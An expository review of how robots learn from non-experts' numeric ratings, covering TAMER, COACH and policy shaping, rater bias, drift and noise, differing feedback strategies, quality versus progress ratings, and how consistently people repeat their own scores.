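# Numeric ratings from non-expert robot teachers: noise, bias and drift

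## What a numeric rating is and how a robot learns from it

To teach a robot by numeric rating, a person watches it act and scores what it does on an ordered scale, for example from 0 to 10. A learning program then shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever scored higher. The technique belongs to interactive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a person supplies some of the signals that an artificial agent learns from by trial and error. It suits people with no training in robotics because they only have to tell good behaviour from bad, and need not write code or even be able to do the task themselves. However, two people often score the same movement differently, and the same person may score it differently half an hour later.

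*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest kind of rating session. Forty-five people each watched a short online video of a human pressing a green button and read what the robot should do. They then rated 200 three-second clips, each showing a robot arm making a single move left, right, forward, backward or down. For each clip they clicked a number from 0 to 10, and the page moved to the next. The session took roughly half an hour. Another 45 people saw the same clips but could click only "good" or "bad".

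All 90 were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and the researchers did not require a background in robotics. Laboratory studies tend to recruit whoever is nearby. For *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues paired 36 people with a robot that played the card game Set. Of these, 27 were students, and 12 reported knowing machine learning well or a fair amount, so "non-expert" describes the group only loosely.

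Rating scales differ between studies. Georgiou and colleagues used 1 to 10, with 1 for "very poor" and 10 for "excellent". In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues gave online workers a slider for training a virtual dog. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock, through doing nothing, to praise and treats, and the researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50. For a real robot, they used a game controller that sent −1, +1 or +4. Yu and colleagues left out negative numbers because scales without them are common in daily life and because negative numbers encourage people to sort behaviour into good and bad. Studies also differ in how much behaviour each rating covers. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored whole attempts at pressing a simulated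 button, whereas the online workers training the virtual dog scored single moves.

The robot did not learn during scoring in either the button study or the card game. Yu and colleagues recorded the clips beforehand and trained 45 separate learners after the scoring, one on each person's ratings.

### States, rewards and advantages

The rater sees an arm and a button, but the learning program uses a few quantities that the rater never sees. The button task is small enough that we can give a value for each one.

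A *state* is a description of the situation in which the robot chooses what to do. Here it consists of the positions of the gripper and the button. For example, the gripper might be 5 centimetres to the left of the point above the button. Yu and colleagues' version of the task had 700 states. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a state. This robot has five actions, each of which moves the gripper 4 to 5 centimetres, so there are 3,500 state-action pairs. The *policy* is the robot's current rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each one. Suppose that in the example state, the robot moves right 80% of the time and moves down, too early, the other 20%.

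A *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result of an action by a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. The rule for the button task gave 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards the button, −0.4 to −0.5 for a move away, −1 for going down in the wrong place and +10 for pressing the button. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) points out that such rules are not as easy to write for most real-world tasks, because the designer has to foresee every obstacle and every trade-off between goals. This difficulty is one good reason to ask people for ratings instead.

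The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward the robot can expect from taking it and then following its policy, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 90%. Moving right earns 0.5 now, and if the robot then presses the button, it earns 10 one step later, so the Q-value of moving right is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. If going down in the wrong place ends the attempt, its Q-value is just its immediate reward, −1.

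The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy achieves on average from the same state. That average is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.4. Moving right has an advantage of 9.5 − 7.4 = 2.1, and going down has an advantage of −1 − 7.4 = −8.4. If the robot learns to move right every time, the average rises to 9.5 and the advantage of moving right falls to zero, although the move is as good as before.

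### What to do with a 6

Suppose the rater gives 6 out of 10 to the clip in which the gripper moves right. If the robot treats such ratings as rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can, it does best by never finishing the task. Knox and Stone (2014) showed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this happens because people mostly give positive scores. Of 46 people who had taught a program to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the last gave equal amounts. If going round in a circle brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, and each later step counts for 99% of the one before, circling forever is worth about 50. The problem is worse on a scale from 0 to 10, since no rating can subtract anything. With the same discounting, a robot that dawdles for an average rating of 4 can collect about 400, while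 pressing the button ends the attempt with at most 10.

Knox and Stone tested this by training simulated cars on models of 19 people's scores. When later reward counted in full, all 19 cars ended with the worst possible performance. Those people had given their scores to a different kind of learner, so the researchers repeated the test with 42 online trainers, who each taught a robot in a grid in real time. The more weight the robot gave to later reward, the less often it reached the goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. Three methods build on this idea, and each treats the 6 differently.

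Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. TAMER learns to predict the rating that the person would give to each action in each state, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future ratings, on the grounds that someone who scores a move towards the button has already taken into account where the move leads. A rating encourages an action only if it is higher than the program's prediction. If the program predicted a 4 for moving right and the person gives a 6, the error is 2, and with a step size of 0.2 the prediction rises to 4.4. If the program had predicted an 8, the same 6 would have lowered the prediction to 7.6.

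TAMER needs negative numbers to try anything new. Knox and Stone found that always picking the action with the best prediction gave enough variety, because a good trainer punishes an unwanted action until its prediction drops below that of another action. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves little room for that drop. If each action has its own prediction and every prediction starts at zero, a bad first move that earns a 2 beats every untried move, and the robot will keep choosing it. Even a 0, the harshest score, would have no effect, because the 2009 algorithm skips the update at zero, which in that algorithm may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention.

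**COACH.** MacGlashan and colleagues treat the rating as an estimate of the advantage, partly because they found that people's ratings depend on the robot's current policy. Their method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), predicts no ratings. It uses each one to change the policy directly:

change in policy settings = learning rate × rating × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ the action's probability)

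The gradient is the direction to move the settings to make the action more probable. Dividing by the probability corrects for frequent actions collecting more ratings. A rating of 6 makes moving right more probable, whatever ratings came before it, and a −6 would change the settings by the same amount in the opposite direction.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference between TAMER and COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay put when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed. The trainer gave it one small reward for staying, and it drove off because that reward had lowered the prediction for staying below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. The demonstration was constructed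 and the trainer was one of the researchers, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often ordinary raters would trigger it.

On a 0–10 scale, COACH makes every action rated above zero more likely, including a premature push downwards that earned a 2. This does no harm in the long run. The proof behind the method requires only that the average rating equal the Q-value minus any amount that is the same for every action in that state. The amount doesn't matter because probabilities sum to one, so raising one action's probability lowers the others. If two actions score 6 and 2, the average update towards the better one is proportional to 6 − 2 = 4. Subtracting 5 from both ratings leaves the difference unchanged, at 1 − (−3) = 4. But this is an average over many ratings of both actions, and each crowdworker in the button study supplied 200 ratings for a task with 3,500 state-action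 pairs. A robot that has received only one rating in a given state becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did there.

**Policy shaping.** A third reading, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed in 2013, treats feedback as evidence about whether an action is right. It takes only "right" and "wrong" labels and assumes that each is correct with probability C. If an action has collected D more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then

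probability that the action is right = C^D ÷ (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives 0.8, two give 0.94, and one of each gives 0.5. The program then multiplies these probabilities by those that the robot has worked out from its own rewards, so the method presupposes that somebody has written a reward rule as well. (The version with several actions and only one correct choice also counts the labels on the other actions.)

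The method needs each rating converted to a label of "right" or "wrong". With a cutoff of 5, a 6 and a 10 both become "right", which loses the information about how much better the 10 was. If the cutoff is instead the rater's own average, which might be 7, the 6 becomes "wrong". When a scale has no negative numbers, someone other than the rater has to choose the cutoff. Griffith and colleagues tested the method in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, where it did about as well as or better than a learner without a teacher, even when only 55% of the labels were correct. However, their teacher was a simulation that made random mistakes, while people also make mistakes that consistently lean in one direction.

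The usual way to get negative values from a rating scale that has none is to subtract its midpoint. Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 from raw ratings before passing them to TAMER, so a 6 became +1 and a 2 became −3. This works if the rater considers 5 neutral. If the rater's neutral score is 7, a 6 is mild criticism, but the robot treats it as praise.

### Bias, drift and noise

To say exactly what has gone wrong in that last case, it helps to split a rating into parts:

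rating = offset of the rater + spread of the rater × quality of the clip + change over time + random error

The offset is how high or low a person scores in general. The spread is how far apart that person's numbers lie when clips differ in quality by one point. *Bias* is a systematic departure from a reference, and in the model it comes from an offset other than 0 or a spread other than 1. *Drift* is a systematic change over time in the number a rater gives to the same clip. *Noise* is the unsystematic differences that remain when one rater scores the same clip again. The equation is a way to keep these terms separate and not a fitted theory of how people judge, though parts of it resemble published work. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of human feedback. *Learning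 Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), in which people set a slider between two robot paths, gives the random error a bell-shaped distribution and leaves other shapes to later work.

Two invented raters, Ana and Ben, illustrate these terms. Ana has an offset of 2 and a spread of 1, while Ben has an offset of 3 and a spread of 0.5. Both score three clips, then score them again later in the session. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither makes a random error the first time.

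| Clip | Quality | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves away from the button | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gripper barely moves | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Gripper presses the button | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Ana's first scores are all two points too high. Ben's bias varies by clip because his scores are too close together. He rates the worst clip two points too high, the middle clip one point too high and the best clip one point too low. On the second viewing, Ana's scores have all drifted down by one point. Ben's scores have not drifted, since their average is the same as before, but noise has raised his score for the first clip by one point and lowered his score for the second by one, which reverses their order.

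These differences affect the robot's learning most near the cut between negative and positive scores. The middle clip has a quality of 4, slightly below the midpoint. After subtracting 5, Ana's first score for it is +1 and Ben's is 0, while the reference score would be −1. TAMER would learn from Ana's score that barely moving is mildly good, and under the 2009 rule it would learn nothing from Ben's.

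A single pair of scores also isn't enough to tell these errors apart. Ana's score for the first clip fell from 4 to 3 because of drift, and Ben's score for the second fell from 5 to 4 because of noise, but both scores dropped by one point. Only the pattern across several repeated clips distinguishes drift from noise. Bias is even harder to detect, because a rater who always scores two points too high is perfectly consistent. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as other people's scores or a programmed reward, which may also be flawed.

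The model assumes that quality is a single number. If it were, and random error were small, all raters would put the clips in the same order even if they used the scale differently. The card game shows how this assumption can fail. A wrong choice of three cards may include two of the three correct cards and satisfy almost none of the game's rules, or include no correct card and satisfy nearly all of them. A rater's feedback strategy, the rule by which they weigh features of the behaviour to produce one score, determines which attempt they consider better. If two raters disagree about this, adjusting the offset and spread of their scores will not reconcile them.

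It also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Yu and colleagues warn that the distance from 5 to 7 may not feel the same to a rater as the distance from 3 to 5. If so, subtracting and averaging ratings distorts them a little. Ratings are distorted further because they can't go past the ends of the scale. Ana would need an 11 for a clip of quality 9, but has to click 10. The change over time, as written, moves all of a person's scores together, but someone who has come to expect more of the robot might mark down only its mediocre moves.

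## What people are scoring when they give a number

Raters who want the same thing from a robot may still follow different feedback strategies. Georgiou and colleagues chose the card game Set to study this because it has several sensible ways to judge a wrong move, none more obvious than the others.

### Partial credit in a card game

Each card in Set has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are either all alike or all different. Each board in the study had 12 cards, and only one of the 220 possible selections of three was a set.

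The researchers described each selection with two counts. The first, *c*, is how many of its cards belong to the solution, and the second, *f*, is how many of its four features meet the rule. On one board, the selected cards A, B and C show three different numbers, so number meets the rule. Shape, color and shading break it, because two cards are squiggles and one is an oval, two are green and one is purple, and two are striped and one is outlined, so f = 1. The solution is A, C and D, which includes two of the selected cards, so c = 2.

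The robot followed a script. Over its first three attempts on one board, it used more and more cards from the solution but met fewer and fewer of the rules. Its fourth attempt was correct. Suppose two raters watched this, with Carla giving 1, 4, 7 or 10 for zero to three cards from the solution, and Ravi giving 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 for zero to four rules met.

| Attempt | c | f | Carla's score | Ravi's score |
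|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth (correct) | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Carla sees a robot getting closer, and Ravi sees one getting worse until it suddenly succeeds. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale, 5.5, turns their scores for the third attempt into +1.5 and −2.5, so a robot would treat Carla's score as praise and Ravi's as criticism. On another board, the script was reversed, so Ravi would see the improvement and Carla the decline.

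Each of the 36 real raters first looked for the set for up to a minute, then saw the solution highlighted on their own screen. The robot then made its attempts on the same board. After each attempt, a ring or a buzzer signalled whether it was correct, and the person typed a score from 1 to 10. The researchers did not tell anyone how to award points. Over eight boards, each person scored 34 attempts, 8 of them correct. Successes averaged 9.87 and failures 4.20. Nobody gave every failure the same score, so everyone gave some partial credit, meaning points for a failed attempt that got something right. The raters themselves had failed to find the set on 173 of 288 boards, but they were no more lenient with the robot on boards they had found hard.

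To recover each person's feedback strategy, Georgiou and colleagues fitted an equation to that person's scores:

score = constant + (weight on c × c) + (weight on f × f)

The equations explained an average of 84% of the variance in a person's scores, ranging from 61% to 98%. Seven people had a statistically significant weight only on f, nine only on c, and 20 on both. Interviews afterwards were consistent with these differences. Some people who seemed to use only one count may have given the other a little weight, since 34 scores are few for detecting a small effect.

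The successes probably inflate the 84%, because they have the highest possible value on both measures and nearly always earned a 10. Based on a calculation from the study's averages and standard deviations, the gap between successes and failures alone accounts for about 57% of the variance in all the scores. It is therefore less certain how well the equations predict scores for failures, where the raters disagreed.

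### Why some consistent rules teach badly

Carla and Ravi agree on the best move, since only the solution earns a 10 from either of them. Georgiou and colleagues tested whether a robot would learn the game equally well from both, in a simulation that used each person's equation as an automatic rater. They shrank the boards to 8 cards and generated 10 million of them, each with a random selection for the equation to score. For each equation, they trained a separate neural network to predict the score from the raw cards and selection, without c and f. To play a new board, the program searched all the selections for the one with the highest predicted score.

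On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Eight cards allow 56 selections, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so many of the networks must have ended close to one extreme or the other. Networks did not do significantly better when the rater knew machine learning, AI or the game, but each comparison had only 12 or 13 experienced raters, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

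Georgiou and colleagues do not explain why some rules were so much better for teaching than others. The following is a possible explanation inferred from the definitions of c and f. Ravi's score depends only on the three chosen cards, so the network has to learn to compare them on four features and can ignore the rest of the board. Once it can do this, searching all 56 selections will find the solution.

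Carla's score also depends on where the solution is. The same three wrong cards may deserve a 7 on one board and a 1 on another, because the other five cards have changed. To predict her scores accurately, the network has to solve the puzzle. Until it can, it is safest predicting an average score for nearly every selection, so choosing the highest of 56 nearly equal predictions is not much better than choosing at random.

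Three cards that meet all four rules are always the solution and always earn a 10 from Carla, which provides a shortcut. But only about one random selection in 56 is the solution, so few of her scores reveal it, whereas every score from Ravi contains some information about the rules. If this explanation is correct, the people who scored only by c should account for many of the worst networks. It remains untested because Georgiou and colleagues compared accuracy by the raters' experience, not by their weights.

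The simulation is also much cleaner than real teaching. It scores selections with an equation, which gives the same selection the same score every time. People are less consistent, and no person could supply 10 million ratings. The result depends on the learner too, since a program that received c and f as inputs could work out either rater's rule from a handful of scores. Georgiou and colleagues caution that the details of Set may not carry over to other tasks. Still, the simulation shows that a rater can be perfectly consistent and right about the goal, yet be a poor teacher for a particular learning program.

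### Correct moves and permitted places

Raters also split over a much simpler task. For *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked online participants to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats.

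The 39 usable participants formed two large groups when sorted by the similarity of their responses. The 15 people in the first group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The 16 in the second rewarded any step onto the path and punished any step into the garden, so a dog that walked along the path away from the house still earned a reward. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. Misunderstanding the task does not explain the split, because 11 of the 16 people in the second group had mentioned getting to the house when they described the goal in their own words.

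These answers also help explain why a robot that adds up ratings may keep walking in a loop. Knox and Stone attributed the problem to people giving mostly positive scores, but participants in the dog study used reward and punishment about equally, and 36 of the 39 still gave responses that would let a dog earn a net reward by walking in a loop. One six-step loop led up the path, through the garden and back to the start. With each step scored from −1 to 1, the loop earned an average total of 1.2 points, because the rewards for correct steps outweighed the punishments for wrong ones.

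Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards as signals of which actions are right, not as a quantity for the learner to collect. The result held when they changed the words on the slider. They gave 40 new people a scale with only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

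### Quality and progress

Raters must also decide how much of the robot's behaviour to judge. After watching a robot work for several minutes, a person might score its last movement, everything it has done so far, or how close it is to finishing. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of rating. Some people rated quality from 0 to 100, and others rated *progress*, the percentage of the task the robot had completed.

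In the main online experiment, 18 people rated quality and another 18 rated progress. Both groups watched the same five recordings of a robot arm making tea, which involved six sub-tasks, including picking up objects, pouring and stirring. In the perfect run, everything went well. In the imperfect run, the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it there carefully. In the unaware run, it failed to pick up the stirrer and made the stirring motion without it. The corrected run began with the same mistake, but the robot went back for the stirrer. In the failed run, it dropped the cup at the beginning. Participants gave 20 ratings for the corrected run and 15 for each of the others.

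The table gives the average rating at the last step and the spread between raters. The spread is the standard deviation across people, averaged over the steps of a run. The researchers did not report it for the perfect run.

| Run | Quality, last step | Progress, last step | Spread in quality | Spread in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.1 | 91.5 | – | – |
| Imperfect | 62.7 | 89.0 | 22.5 | 16.1 |
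| Unaware | 23.1 | 61.3 | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Corrected | 82.0 | 94.1 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Failed | 91.0 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 15.6 |

The failed run produced no tea, yet its final quality rating was almost as high as the perfect run's. According to Yu and colleagues, people rated the quality of the stretch they had just watched. After dropping the cup, the robot continued with the later sub-tasks, and its final movements were smooth, so a person judging only those movements would have no reason to mark them down. But a robot that treated the last score as a rating of the whole attempt would learn that the failed run was nearly perfect.

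This explanation does not account for the imperfect run. The robot dropped the cup at step 10 of 15 and then finished the task, but its quality rating still ended at only 62.7. The middle half of the ratings spanned about 44 points, compared with 10 in the failed run. Some people may have continued to hold the drop against the robot while others judged only what came after it, and "quality" could mean either.

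Progress ratings followed the task more closely. The researchers built a reference for each run by adding a point when the robot completed part of the task and subtracting one when it went backwards. The correlation between this reference and the average progress rating ranged from 0.895 for the failed run to 0.983 for the perfect one. In the unaware run, the robot completed five of six sub-tasks, or 83%, but the average rating was 61.3, so people were not simply counting sub-tasks.

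The spread between raters was smaller for progress in all four runs, though the evidence is strong only for the failed run. For the unaware and corrected runs, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But at the last step, the imperfect run scored almost the same on progress as the perfect run, so a robot that learned only from progress ratings would gain little by putting the cup down gently.

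Yu and colleagues then took a real robot arm to the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by, turning away anyone familiar with robots. Each person steered the arm with a game controller to pour a topping onto ice cream. They then watched a replay of their attempt, which paused ten times so they could rate both quality and progress. Every failed attempt ended with a progress rating below 90, while successful attempts averaged 98.8. The spread between people was 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for quality.

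This comparison is weaker than it looks because each person rated a different attempt. Some of the spread in quality ratings must reflect real differences in how well people steered, while progress rises from about 0 to 100 in any successful attempt. An experimenter also explained both kinds of rating again at every stop, which would not normally happen online. Rating progress does not seem to take more effort or time than rating quality. In a separate online experiment with two groups of 20, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in workload, and both groups took 22 to 23 minutes. They did not train a robot on either kind of rating, so the study does not show which one teaches better.

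*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares people's ratings of how far a simulated robot completed its task with the score the simulation computed. For 214 clips from 17 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.83, so the clips fell in mostly the same order on both measures. Agreement was lower where success depended on something hard to see, such as speed. In one group of tasks with humanoid robots, the ratings differed from the computed score because the two measured different things. The score rewarded staying upright and moving forward, but raters did not regard the resulting movement as walking or crawling.

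### Rewards for what the robot should do next

People may also use a rating to comment on future behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes 18 people who taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could first click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback.

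Many people used object rewards as directions. While Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or empty baking tray on it. Since an empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, the researchers concluded that these people were telling Sophie what to pick up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. In interviews, many people said they had tried to indicate the next object.

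The learning program could not represent such a message. It ignored which object the person had clicked and credited every reward to what Sophie had just done. If she had just put down the eggs, a reward that meant "now take the bowl" made her more likely to put down the eggs again in the same situation. All but one of the participants still managed to teach her the task. Some rewards may also have been encouragement. Nearly 70% of all rewards were positive, and several people said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback.

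The game made guidance easy, because people could send rewards while Sophie was moving and could point at things. Someone who scores a finished three-second recording has much less chance to steer the next action. The participants were also not all beginners, and on average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. Still, the idea that a rating can be about future behaviour has lasted. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which classifies the ways people teach robots, defines evaluative feedback as positive or negative signals about past behaviour or behaviour that the teacher assumes is coming.

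### Changing the question

Thomaz and colleagues planned to fix the problem by changing the game. The left mouse button would still send feedback, but right-clicking an object would send guidance, and Sophie would then choose an action involving that object. Several projects from 2026 also narrow what a person has to judge.

One approach is to fix partial credit in advance. In *ACAP* (2026), people review recordings of robots with a written scoring guide beside the video. When the task is to put four flowers into a vase, the guide gives 25% for each flower the robot has released in the vase. People can still give scores in between if the physical result warrants them. In Set, such a guide would make Carla and Ravi score alike, but someone would have to decide whether to award points for cards or for rules. If the reasoning about the simulation is right, awarding points for cards would produce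 consistent scores that are hard to learn from.

Another approach divides the judgement into parts. With the interface in *HELP* (2026), people mark only the moments when the state of the task changes and give each a signed progress value, so a setback can count against the robot. They also write down what happened and why the attempt was succeeding or failing, which shows what they based the number on.

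*Grana* (2026) compares direct scoring with an interface in which people mark where each sub-task begins and ends, and separately mark stretches of poor execution. Twelve people annotated 100 recordings. Direct scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video and had an acceptance rate of 0.76, compared with 1.5 minutes and 0.90 for the marking interface. Marking the two separately would also help with the tea-making robot, since an annotator could record both that the final movements were smooth and that the cup was missing.

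The most direct attempt to make people answer the question that a learning program assumes they are answering used choices between pairs of clips, not numeric ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues describe it in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used a simple driving game in which the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People saw two short stretches of driving and chose one.

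A learning program relies on an assumption about what such a choice is based on. One possible assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the points earned within it. Another is that they prefer the stretch with the lower *regret*, the number of points the decisions lose compared with the best possible driving. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves and collects a coin, for a total of −2, while another makes three moves along the shortest route, for −3. The first has the higher partial return. But if it ends up four moves farther from the destination than the second, it is three points worse off overall, and the second has the lower regret.

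The researchers tried three ways to make people's choices fit one assumption or the other. First, they displayed each stretch's partial return or regret next to it. With about 40 people in each group, both displays shifted choices significantly in the intended direction. This shows only that people can be influenced, because computing either number requires knowing the reward that the program is supposed to learn.

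Training people to calculate either regret or partial return also worked, with 10 people in each group. The learning program learned better rewards from people trained in regret, but worse ones from people trained in partial return. When people trained in the driving game and then made choices in a new spaceship game, only those trained in partial return shifted significantly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. People without this training were already closer to the regret assumption, which also left less room for change.

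The easiest method was to reword the question. One group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third group of nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The wording about decisions moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, neither new wording significantly affected the assumption it targeted, and a question meant to encourage a third way of choosing moved people significantly towards regret.

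These participants had all learned the game's points system before they made any choices, but a person scoring a household robot has no such system to go by. A rating from 0 to 10 also has to be the right size, whereas a choice only has to put two clips in the right order. Even if a question leads people to judge the right thing, they may still give it different numbers.

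## How consistently one person rates the same action

Researchers can measure how consistently a person rates by showing them the same clips again later and comparing the two sets of ratings. Yu and colleagues built this test into the button study without telling the raters.

### The same hundred clips, twice

The 200 clips were 100 clips shown twice in the same order, so clip 101 repeated clip 1 about 15 minutes later. Together, the 100 clips showed six attempts to press the button by a robot that had only partly learned the task. Three attempts succeeded and three failed. Three robotics experts tried the session beforehand, and none noticed the repetition. The 45 crowdworkers who gave binary feedback and the 45 who gave scalar feedback received the same pay and almost identical instructions. To keep out automated accounts, the researchers accepted only workers with at least 50 approved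 tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%.

People rated the clips in the same order both times, so for almost every clip, the clip just before it cannot explain a changed rating. However, all the first ratings came from the first half of the session and all the second ratings from the second half. Most people's average rating shifted between the halves, so the differences between first and second ratings include drift as well as noise.

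On average, people who gave binary feedback repeated their own label for 76.3% of the clips. People who gave scalar feedback repeated the exact number for only 25.2%, came within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. Binary feedback was significantly more consistent than scalar feedback when scalar ratings had to match exactly or within one point. With a tolerance of two points, the difference was not significant (p = 0.775), and Yu and colleagues conclude that it disappears if small mismatches count as agreement.

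Two points is a generous tolerance on such a short scale. A rater who first gives a clip a 5 can give it anything from 3 to 7 the second time and still count as consistent. Ratings of 4 and 6 also count as consistent, although a robot that subtracts 5 from each rating would treat the 4 as criticism and the 6 as praise.

### Agreement by luck

A wide tolerance also makes accidental agreement more likely. Suppose someone ignores the robot and picks each rating at random from 0 to 10. Two ratings of the same clip can then form 121 equally likely pairs. The ratings are identical in 11 of these pairs (9.1%). They are one point apart in another 20, because each of the ten neighbouring pairs (0 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on) can occur in either order. That makes 31 pairs (25.6%) within one point. Another 18 pairs are two points apart, which brings the total within two points to 49 (40.5%). If the only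 choices are "good" and "bad", random ratings match half the time.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the usual formula for removing this luck:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For binary feedback, it is (0.763 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.53. The formula also works when near misses count as agreement. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* covers this case in a more general form.

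| Feedback | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50.0% | 0.53 |
| Scalar, exact match | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Scalar, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| Scalar, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

After this correction, the difference at a tolerance of two points reverses, with scalar feedback ahead by 0.63 to 0.53. At a tolerance of one point, binary feedback is still ahead. Which type of feedback is ahead therefore depends on the tolerance, and nothing about how robots learn makes two points the right choice.

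The correction for chance also assumes that all values are equally likely. If a rater uses only the numbers from 5 to 9, each equally often, 19 of the 25 possible pairs are within two points of each other. Chance agreement is then 76%, and an observed 77.7% falls to 0.07 after correction. With binary feedback, if someone calls 80% of clips good, chance agreement is 68%, and an observed 76.3% falls to 0.26. Yu and colleagues describe most people's ratings as balanced, so the typical rater is probably less extreme than these examples. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, calculates chance agreement from how often the rater used each value, but it requires each person's ratings and not just the group averages.

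Another objection is that people who take a task seriously don't click at random. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They knew the right answers, so they could estimate how often two people had agreed by guessing. With two options, the estimate was about 16%, compared with 50% under the equal-likelihood assumption. With eight options, it was about 11%, compared with 12.5%. Plain percentage agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, compared with 69% for the equal-likelihood correction and 31% for Cohen's kappa.

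The bars were designed so that people would hesitate only between the two longest, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere. But people rating a robot probably hesitate in a similar way. Someone who sees the gripper move away from the button may hesitate between 2 and 3 but not between 2 and 9. If so, the correction penalizes binary feedback too much, and its 0.53 is too low to show that scalar feedback is more consistent.

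### Consistent in order but not in value

Percentages of agreement also don't show whether a person's ratings rose or fell. Two invented raters, Mei and Omar, first give four clips the same ratings, then rate them again.

| Clip | First rating (both) | Mei, second | Omar, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Every rating changes by exactly two points, so Mei and Omar both have 0% exact agreement and 100% agreement within two points. But Mei has become stricter and still ranks the clips in the same order, while Omar swaps A with B and C with D.

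The *mean absolute difference* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. It is 2 for both raters, so it does not distinguish them, but it is easy to interpret because it is in points on the scale. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) uses a similar measure, the distance between two grades that a person gave the same work without knowing it was a repeat. Yu and colleagues do not report a mean absolute difference, but their percentages give a lower limit. The ratings were one point apart for 33.0% of clips, two apart for 19.5% and at least three apart for 22.3%, so the average change was at least 0.330 × 1 + 0.195 × 2 + 0.223 × 3 ≈ 1.4 points.

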